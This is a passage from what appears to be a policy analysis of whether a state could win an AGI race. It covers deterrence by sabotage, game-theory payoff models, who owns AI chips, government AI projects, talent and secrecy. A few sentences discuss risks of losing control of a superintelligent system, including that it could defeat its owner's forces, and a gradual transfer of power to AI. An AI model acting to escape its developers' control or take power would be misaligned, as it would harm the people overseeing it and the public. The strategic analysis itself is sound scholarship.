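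The outcome is different if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose two economies start at the same size and one follows the other's path a year later. The leader's output doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5. After the first year it is twice the size of the follower, and less than a year after that it is almost nine times the size, although the lag is still one year. Such growth would eventually run into limits on energy, land and materials. The follower could then catch up, unless the leader had already taken the scarce resources. So a state could become economically dominant only if its growth kept accelerating and its rivals did not act to stop it.

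### Why a race worth winning is dangerous

Katzke and Futerman doubt that rivals would do nothing. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. If the first assumption is false, losing the race is tolerable, and if the second is false, there may be nobody to race against. But Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

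The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expected its deterrent to stop working would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. It would have to attack before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which lagging states regularly went to war.

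The rival could also steal the leader's work. Good security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could not keep up by spying would have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid this.

- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would not need to race against it.
- The United States might hide how close it was, but construction, electricity use and supply chains would probably give the project away.
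- China might expect to win and so have no reason to attack, but this would require a very close race in which the Americans had no lead to spend on safety.

They dismiss the first possibility too quickly. Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to recognise the importance of AGI late, and Beijing's behaviour so far is consistent with that. An American government could race now to finish before they do. It would be betting that they would still not notice in the last year, when the project was largest and its results were hardest to hide.

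Some specialists also question whether faster AGI development makes war more likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that it could make relations between the powers more stable.

The second danger is that the winner loses control of its system. Katzke and Futerman think that a gradual lead is unlikely to bring dominance, because rivals would see it coming and either copy the technology or intervene. Only a very rapid jump would leave them no time to respond, but it would also make the system hardest to control, since methods that worked on one generation of models might fail on the next and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. Losing control would also do more harm, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably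 defeat its owner's. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They also warn that a system its owners did control would concentrate power inside the winning state.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing weakens the research meant to prevent such an accident. If racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous behaviour, which is of little use if racing keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails. Even if AI were perfectly aligned, meaning that it acted as its developers intended, other dangers would remain, such as a preventive war, deliberate misuse, or a gradual transfer of power to AI as competition pushed people to rely on it more.

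None of this proves that a race would have no winner, because a state could take enormous risks and be lucky. But it does undermine a common argument for expecting a winner, which is that an intelligence explosion would make even a temporary lead decisive. Such an explosion would also make it less likely that any government could control the result, so someone who becomes more confident that progress will be explosive should become less confident that a state will be able to use its lead.

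### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

If states expected rivals to attack any AGI project that came close to success, they might all decide not to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence on this basis. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its projects. Rivals might begin with covert operations to spoil its training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres only as a last resort.

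*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes a forecast in this proposal from a recommendation. The forecast is that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it and would therefore threaten or carry out sabotage, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that the two countries should develop AI slowly and together while each remained able to sabotage the other. The recommendation might be good even if the forecast is wrong, but only the forecast gives a reason to expect that neither country will win alone. The forecast fails if any one of its steps is wrong. For example, if Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence soon, they have no reason to threaten anyone over it yet.

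In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND disputes the second step. He thinks the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons, and he prefers mutual restraint and greater resilience. But the former special forces operators who toured a data centre for Gladstone AI found a cheap way to disable it for months. The two claims are compatible because stopping a national effort spread over many sites is much harder than disabling one building.

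Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence but doubt that it can last. Bombing data centres does not stop researchers from improving algorithms and chips, and after enough improvement a developer might not need a large data centre. AI could also make a project very hard to hack, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. A state that wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful model in a hidden facility might then fire them. Deterrence also works only if each side knows that the other believes in it. But a few years of delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or a race brings the greater risk of nuclear war.

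An article from the Lowy Institute argues that deterrence fails for a more basic reason. Nuclear weapons produced a stalemate, but whoever reached AGI first would have an almost endless monopoly, so each side would have an incentive to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other did. The article calls this situation the "suicide region". Both governments know that the technology could kill everyone, but they race anyway because each fears the other's victory more and only the winner would get the prize.

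Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how this could be rational. An American government believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. The government also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if inspections or an agreement reduced China's chance of building superintelligence to 5 per cent, the same government would do better to hold back. The Lowy article treats the race as almost inescapable because it assumes that the rival will keep going. It also takes the most extreme view of how long a lead lasts, a "near infinity" of monopoly. If the monopoly lasted a year, losing the race would be bad but would not mean the permanent loss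 of sovereignty.

### When would states hold back?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, shows how the value of coming first affects a state's choice. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a loss c from the greater risk of catastrophe.

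A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back, which both prefer, and one in which both accelerate. The “both accelerate” outcome is stable because a country whose rival is accelerating loses c anyway, so accelerating too can only improve its chance of coming first.

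With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain from accelerating alone is 2.

| | Catastrophe cost c = 1 | Catastrophe cost c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

A shorter lead can have the same effect. If the follower catches up quickly and gets most of the benefit, so that B is 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating alone falls to 0.5. Even the lower cost of 1 is then enough to make mutual restraint stable. So states have less reason to race if they do not expect the winner to dominate.

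Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI probably won't arrive in the next round and the slower pace brings higher payoffs in the meantime. This suggests that an agreement would be hardest to sustain when AGI looked closest. Each country could threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheated, but only if it could detect the cheating. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries have the same payoffs and view of the risks, which may be far from true of the United States and China.

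*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. Root starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find conditions in which repetition helps. In Root's model, cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible only when the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Mutual sabotage is a plausible way for a race to end without a winner, but it would leave both countries poorer than cooperation would.

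Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more optimistic because they dispute the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not dominate. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks further. A state that holds back while its rival races still gets 0. With these payoffs, each state does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

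Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma, but put a larger gap between the outcomes. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither pair claims to have measured these values, but the values affect how much trust a state needs. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in three under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, or more than one in nine under Katzke and Futerman's.

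Someone like Aschenbrenner would reject both sets of numbers, because he thinks racing alone could bring a decisive advantage and doubts that rivals would keep an agreement. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors would not need to be perfect. A superintelligence project would need data centres large enough for satellites to see, and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or to do it with much less compute.

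Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a government that starts racing can create the competitor it meant to beat. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI yet, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. An all-out project by one government might convince the other that it had to follow.

A government can also prepare for a future in which it neither wins nor reaches an agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. It recommends making the US AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that could survive coming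 second would have a higher B, and so less reason to accelerate.

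## Whether a state could out-build and out-hire the companies

Game theory of this kind treats a country as one player that can accelerate whenever it likes. A government would need chips, money and researchers to accelerate with its own project, and companies currently have more of all three. The evidence suggests that a government could take over what the companies have built much more easily than it could catch up with them.

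### Who owns the chips

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. In 2019 governments and universities owned about 60 per cent of the computing power in the sample. By 2025 their share had fallen to about 15 per cent, companies owned about 80 per cent, and the rest had mixed owners. About three quarters of the total computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China.

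The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the gap between them doubled about every two years. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, is at the US Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory and cost about $600 million. In March 2025 it had 22 per cent of the performance of xAI's Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion. The sample covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. But governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so complete data would probably show a smaller public share.

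Epoch AI, a research institute whose staff also worked on that study, has since used chip sales to estimate who owns AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of simple calculations per second. It estimates that Google had about 5 million at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

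Many of these chips are rented to other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. An Epoch AI researcher guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million ever sold. A government that merged the AI laboratories but left the cloud companies alone would therefore acquire few chips, because most of what it took over would be rental contracts.

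The largest single sites belong to companies too. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and other records.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Solstice (planned) | US Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | about 230,000 | – |
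| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| El Capitan | US Energy Department | about 44,000 | – |

Solstice, the largest AI system the Energy Department has planned, will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the department's Argonne laboratory. The figure in the table assumes that each chip is equivalent to 2.3 H100s. On that assumption, Solstice would be about five times as powerful as El Capitan but have less than a sixth of Colossus 2's current capacity. The companies' sites are also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, if a public system took two years to go from announcement to operation, the record would rise about tenfold in the meantime.

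### What the Genesis Mission builds

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order never mentions AGI, although the effort it describes sounds like the AGI programme that the Review Commission had asked for a year earlier. According to the Department of Energy (2025), the mission's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

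The mission builds a shared platform that connects the supercomputers at the national laboratories with secure cloud computing and gives scientists access to data that federal agencies have collected over decades. The Energy Department is also to provide AI models for particular sciences, agents that plan experiments and test hypotheses, and links to robotic laboratories. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. He had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them.

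The order does not specify an amount of funding or a new supercomputer. The platform's first demonstration, the prize competitions and the fellowships all depend on available funds, which in practice means they depend on Congress. The order also directs the energy secretary to look for computing resources "available through industry partners", so the government expects to use some of the companies' capacity.

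Genesis could still be useful to a later AGI project. It will leave the government with a procedure for vetting outside users, rules for sharing models and classified data with companies, and experience of running AI agents in secure facilities. The government also has the federal datasets, which no company has in full. They would help a model that already reasons well to do physics or chemistry, but it is less clear that they would help anyone build such a model.

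### China's shortage of chips

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, less than any one of the largest American owners. The count leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, and both could be large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggling through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which includes rented capacity, estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's total. Even on that estimate, China has little more than half as much as Google.

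Most of these chips also belong to companies. The Chinese state contributes mainly by planning where data centres go and supplying them with land and power. Its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme moves them to western regions with cheap electricity. Hanso (2025), writing for the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that the programme aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations a second) by 2025. In 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres. The 300-exaflop target is hard to compare with Epoch AI's figures because it is measured in 32-bit calculations, while Epoch AI mostly counts the simpler 8-bit calculations that many AI models use.

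Cheap electricity makes up for some of the disadvantage of weaker chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned one-gigawatt site in the same region. Filled with chips as efficient as Horinger's, that site would have about a third of Colossus 2's present capacity, and more with newer chips. It might begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, but DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

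Electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, however. Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it running. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but still produce only about a ninth as much computing power. Chinese chips also have worse software. Epoch AI describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

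Imports could increase China's computing power faster than any state programme. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing has been limiting these imports, so its import policy and Washington's export controls may both matter more to China's position in the next few years than how much the Chinese government is willing to spend.

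### Company money and public money

In *Situational Awareness* Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, but companies have raised very large sums without Congress. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Levin and Maas's 2020 paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap* puts the peaks of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at about 0.4 per cent each. The increase alone is larger than either project's peak, though some of the investment has nothing to do with frontier AI.

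Levin and Maas thought a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which at the time they wrote meant 0.4 per cent of GDP or about $80 billion a year, would be effectively beyond private companies. Four American companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive public supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues' sample, cost about $600 million each, less than a thousandth of what the four companies planned to spend.

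Public money matters more in China, but the sums are still smaller. The Bank of China's promised funding comes to $28 billion a year, and not all of it is for AI. Inner Mongolia has signed AI computing projects worth about $27 billion, according to The Next Web.

Comparisons of private investment make China look weaker than it is. They usually count what investors put into start-ups, but a lot of Chinese public money arrives through other channels, such as bank loans, cheap land and power, research grants and the budgets of state-owned companies. Some of it does reach start-ups through funds that look private, as WireScreen found at Moonshot. But the same comparisons also leave out most of the American total, because Google and Microsoft pay for data centres largely from their own earnings. Counting the missing money on both sides would probably widen America's lead in absolute terms.

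The companies may eventually need outside funding. Epoch AI expected capital spending by the five largest American owners to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to use savings, borrow more or slow down. A government can borrow more cheaply than any company and doesn't need to make a profit. If investors lost confidence before anyone reached AGI, a state willing to keep paying might be the only one still building. Based on a study of Anthropic's expansion, however, Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

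### How large could an AI Manhattan Project be?

Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run the US government could complete by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent on the scale of the Apollo program. Their estimate, published in the July 2025 Epoch AI newsletter *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, was 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. That was about 500 times as large as the biggest run so far and 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4. They weren't predicting or recommending such a project.

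Their first method starts with spending. NASA's whole budget at the height of Apollo was about 0.8 per cent of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year in 2025. (Levin and Maas's figure of 0.4 per cent covers Apollo alone.) Multiplying the following numbers gives the size of the run.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion |
| Share that buys hardware | 0.8 |
| Three years of buying, with chips 30 per cent better value each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 |
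| Operations per second for each dollar, at 16-bit precision | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Seconds in a 100-day run | 8.64 × 10⁶ |
| Fraction of the chips' peak speed that training achieves | 0.4 |
| Gain from using 8-bit precision | 2 |
| Total operations | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |

The other method starts with chips. Berg and Ho extend the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and estimate that the United States would own about 27 million H100-equivalents. They say these would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Under the table's assumptions about speed and precision, the total is a little under 2 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure. The difference is small for an estimate of this kind.

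They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. Gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply that, and the president could use emergency powers to put the project at the front of the queue for equipment. But their estimate is probably too low, because they multiply the chips' full power draw by the same 0.4 that they use for speed. A chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed can still use most of its rated power, and Epoch AI's database now puts the average consumption of AI data centres at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. On that basis, the project would need 11 to 15 gigawatts.

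Putting all this in one place would be hard. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 gigawatts for computing when it is finished in 2028. The project could instead spread a run over several sites. Berg and Ho assumed a single site because that is the hardest case for supplying power.

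The $244 billion in their scenario no longer looks extraordinary. Four companies planned to spend more than twice that in 2026, although their spending also covers buildings and ordinary cloud services. The government would contribute mainly by bringing together chips that the companies now divide among dozens of sites and millions of customers. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would make the largest training run four or five times bigger and speed up scaling by about a year.

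More recent figures lead to a similar result. If the computing power of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. A project with 27 million would have about five times as much, which a single company site would reach about 16 months later. So the American government could gain at most a little over a year by pooling the chips, and it would have to take them away from search engines, advertising systems and paying customers.

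A government that tried to buy its own chips instead would compete with those companies for a limited supply. Some of the extra money would only raise prices, which Berg and Ho acknowledge leaving out. They also warn that developers have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that more chips don't shorten all of these experiments. A war over Taiwan, one of the most likely reasons for starting such a project, would also cut off most of the supply of new chips.

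### Pay, clearances and citizenship

A government can acquire chips more easily than it can hire researchers. The main American civil service pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, and experienced staff at the leading laboratories commonly earn several times a senior official's salary. Some agencies can pay above the scale for rare skills, but not nearly enough to match what the companies pay.

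Security rules reduce the number of candidates further. A clearance normally requires American citizenship and can take many months, and a large share of the researchers at American laboratories were born abroad, many of them in China. A project that accepted only cleared citizens would lose some of the best people in the field. President Trump also made ordinary hiring harder in February 2025, when he ordered agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with exceptions for national security.

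Governments can avoid these limits, as they have before, by having another organization employ the staff. Universities and companies run nearly all the Energy Department's national laboratories under contract, so the staff are not on the civil service pay scale. The Manhattan Project also relied on contractors. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant. The project also employed refugee scientists from enemy countries, which shows that a government will bend its security rules when it is frightened enough. Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture would presumably keep researchers on company salaries.

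Contracting with the companies gets the government their existing researchers at roughly the same price. The government gains more researchers only if some people who would refuse to work for a company would work for the state. In wartime there might be many such people, but some researchers would also leave a company that became a military project, and those from abroad might have to leave.

China's state institutes have recruited some well-known scientists from abroad, such as Zhu Songchun. But the people who built the strongest Chinese language models work at private companies, and might leave if the state took the companies over.

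### Why Chinese models lag less than Chinese hardware

Chinese models are closer to the leading models than China's computing power alone would suggest. Huawei's site at Horinger has about as much computing power in late 2026 as the world's largest site had in August 2024. Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, fewer than Colossus had in February 2025. That puts this one site two to three years behind, but Chinese developers also have other sites and rent capacity abroad.

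The lag in models is much shorter. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and R1 did about as well as o1 on standard tests of mathematics and programming. Counted from the full release of o1 in December, the lag was less than two months. But a lag between public releases doesn't account for models that an American company is still using only internally. Developers can also prepare a model for well-known tests, or train it on a rival's answers, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

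The Singapore Consensus estimate of 3 to 12 months is broader because it covers several kinds of ability, but it compares open-weight models with the frontier rather than one country with another. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so it is a reasonable rough guide to China's lag. A single figure for that lag would hide how a developer's position within the range varies by ability.

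Hardware and models differ partly because training the best model takes only a fraction of the leader's computing power. Pilz and colleagues find that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A follower with a tenth of the leader's capacity could therefore do a run of the same size if it used nearly all its chips, though it would have few left for experiments or customers. Followers also need fewer experiments, because the leader has already shown what works.

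That saving would matter less in an intelligence explosion. A leader whose AI systems did the research would want to run as many copies as its total supply of chips allowed. Two countries with equally good models but a tenfold difference in compute could then make progress at very different speeds. The more likely such an explosion is, the more the hardware gap matters relative to the lag in models.

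### Three earlier state projects

The Manhattan Project is the usual evidence that a determined state can win a technological race. It cost about $2 billion at the time. Berg and Ho calculate that its peak share of national output would be about $122 billion a year in 2025. Most of the money paid for plants that made uranium and plutonium for bombs. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, partly because of Soviet spies.

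The comparison with AI fails in one important respect because the Manhattan Project had no private competitors. No company was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942, since only a government would have bought one, and the project could recruit most of the relevant physicists. An American AGI project would start behind several companies that already have products, revenue and larger budgets than any public laboratory.

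Japan's Fifth Generation project is closer in subject. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought the country's computer companies together in a ten-year programme to build machines that would reason by logical inference, running many steps in parallel. Foreign governments saw it as a serious attempt to lead the world in AI. The researchers built working prototypes, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that there was little demand for specialised ones. The project had also committed to formal logic, while the methods that later succeeded learned from large amounts of data. A private industry can also bet on the wrong method, but competing firms are less likely to all make the same bet.

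The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, made a similar mistake. Levin and Maas describe its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what people would now call AGI. They think DARPA misjudged how much basic science was still missing.

The race to sequence the human genome is the best example of a state and a company working on the same problem. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, took 13 years and cost the equivalent of $400 million a year. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would finish sooner and for much less money by breaking the whole genome into fragments, reading them all and using computers to put them back in order. The public project sped up in response. The two sides announced drafts together in June 2000, so neither clearly won.

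Celera used data that the public project had been releasing, so its speed is a poor measure of what it could have done alone. The public scientists released their results quickly partly to stop a company from controlling them, and they succeeded. A government trying to win a race to AGI would want to keep control of its results. But the case shows that a company can start eight years after a state project and catch up once the methods are known, and that a state can respond to private competition by moving faster.

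### When a large push helps

Levin and Maas's theory explains most of these outcomes. They say a problem has a large "surface area" when people can divide it into well-defined parts and work on them at the same time. A government can then make progress faster by spending more. When the next step is a discovery that nobody knows how to make, extra money does little. The United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know which problems to solve. By 1942 they had a list of problems that engineers could work on in parallel, including enriching uranium and designing the explosives that set off the bomb.

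They call the period in which a large push would succeed within a few years the "runway". AI development might not have reached the runway yet, or it might already be there without most people noticing. There might also be no runway, if AGI depended on one final idea that was cheap to use once somebody had it. In that case a state's money would bring almost no advantage, and a small laboratory or a university could win.

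To judge how close the runway is, Levin and Maas suggest looking for several signs:

- researchers can list the remaining problems and explain how solving them would produce AGI
- they can predict how performance will improve with more computing power, data or training time
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights
- there are several ways around each obstacle
- experiments give quick results
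- laboratories or governments suddenly start raising and spending far more money

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that the runway had probably not begun. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded to provide that much. That is no longer true, and companies are now spending as if more computing power reliably produces better models. But they also have customers for their existing models, so their spending doesn't prove that they know how to reach AGI. The same spending would be equally rational if AI stopped well short of AGI but was still very profitable.

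If the theory is right, a state may struggle to win by spending more. A large push helps most when the path is clear, but by then companies can see it too, and they no longer have to wait for a government to pay. In the 1940s this didn't matter, because the bomb had no commercial value. With AI, investors can expect a return at every stage, so companies may finish much of the engineering before officials are sure it is worth doing. If important discoveries are still missing, a state can keep funding unfashionable research like that in Wuhan, but it cannot ensure that it makes them before a rival does.

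Chinese chipmaking fits the theory better than AGI does. Chinese engineers know that advanced chips and fast memory are possible because foreign companies sell them, and many firms can share the work. A large state programme should help with a problem like this, but results will take time. Huawei's main plan for catching up with Nvidia's performance is to stack circuits in layers, and Epoch AI does not expect Huawei's first AI chip of this kind until 2030.

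## Whether secrecy favours a state

A government that cannot out-build or out-hire the companies might still beat them if it were better at keeping secrets. Some writers expect developers to start hiding their methods and progress, and think this would favour a state-linked developer. Governments have powers to keep secrets that companies lack, but secrecy slows research, and companies can hide much of their work themselves.

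### What a government can do that a company cannot

A government can classify the work and imprison an employee who leaks it, while a company can dismiss or sue the employee. In *Lock down the labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner counts this among the powers only a government has. He cites an unnamed security expert who thinks that if China made stealing AGI its top priority, only something close to a government project could reduce China's chance of success to below 10 per cent.

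Governments can also spy. A company that broke into a competitor's network would be committing a crime, but intelligence agencies do this routinely to foreign targets. A state project could therefore read its foreign rivals' unpublished work while publishing nothing itself.

A state project also doesn't need customers, so it could use its best model only for its own research and tell nobody that the model existed.

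Companies can match some of this. Aschenbrenner himself points to trading firms such as Jane Street, where an employee could reportedly give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep their secrets. He thinks that only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know the details of a breakthrough. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a task force of about 40 people from across the industry. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to reach "security level 5", the top of a scale devised by RAND, within three years. That level should stop most high-priority operations by the most capable attackers. A company can also withhold a model from ordinary customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

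Governments do not always keep secrets well, either. Foreign hackers have stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on LessWrong, notes that RAND's experts disagreed about what security level 5 would require, and that some doubted any system could seriously hinder the best attackers. If those doubters are right, a state's own project would leak too.

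The same post suggests another way secrecy could help a state. It predicts that the US government will partner with one company if AGI comes soon, and advises companies that want to be chosen to have very tight security in place beforehand. The government would then gain control of a project that the company already knew how to protect.

### What secrecy costs

Researchers working under the strictest security would have to wait for approval before running some experiments or using new tools. *Implications of the AI security gap* adds that they might not be allowed to take experimental data out of the secure system, in case it revealed too much about the weights. They would have fewer colleagues to consult and see fewer results from other teams. They could also make only limited use of the newest models, because nobody would trust those models yet. That restriction would hurt most during an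 intelligence explosion, which depends on AI systems doing the research.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research, but thinks the United States would do better to advance at 90 per cent of full speed and keep its lead than to have everything stolen. Whether he is right depends on how much security slows research. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of a rival that does its own research at the developer's original speed. The rival would catch up in ten years if security slowed the developer by 10 per cent, and in two years if it halved the developer's speed. The 10 per cent is Aschenbrenner's illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

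Strong security causes delay, so a company has little reason to adopt it if its competitors don't. But Forethought points out that a government could require it of every company.

Some researchers would leave a secret project. Harris and Harris say that proper security would mean constant monitoring, inspection of personal phones, and preferably a site far from any city. They suspect that many of the best researchers would put up with this because they see superintelligence as a calling. But vetting could exclude many researchers. A senior researcher at one laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), says that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He thinks this probably matters most to the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain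 from showing what they can do.

A closed project can also miss ideas from outside. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that openness has helped Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. The laboratories publish their models and learn from the many people who use and adapt them. A state laboratory without customers would get none of this feedback.

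A secret project could still use what others publish as freely as anyone else. Harris and Harris say, for example, that DeepSeek made its training more than ten times as efficient with three fairly simple techniques, which it then described publicly. A developer therefore loses least from secrecy when its rivals keep publishing. If all developers stop publishing, each has to rediscover what the others know.

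### Bostrom on open and closed development

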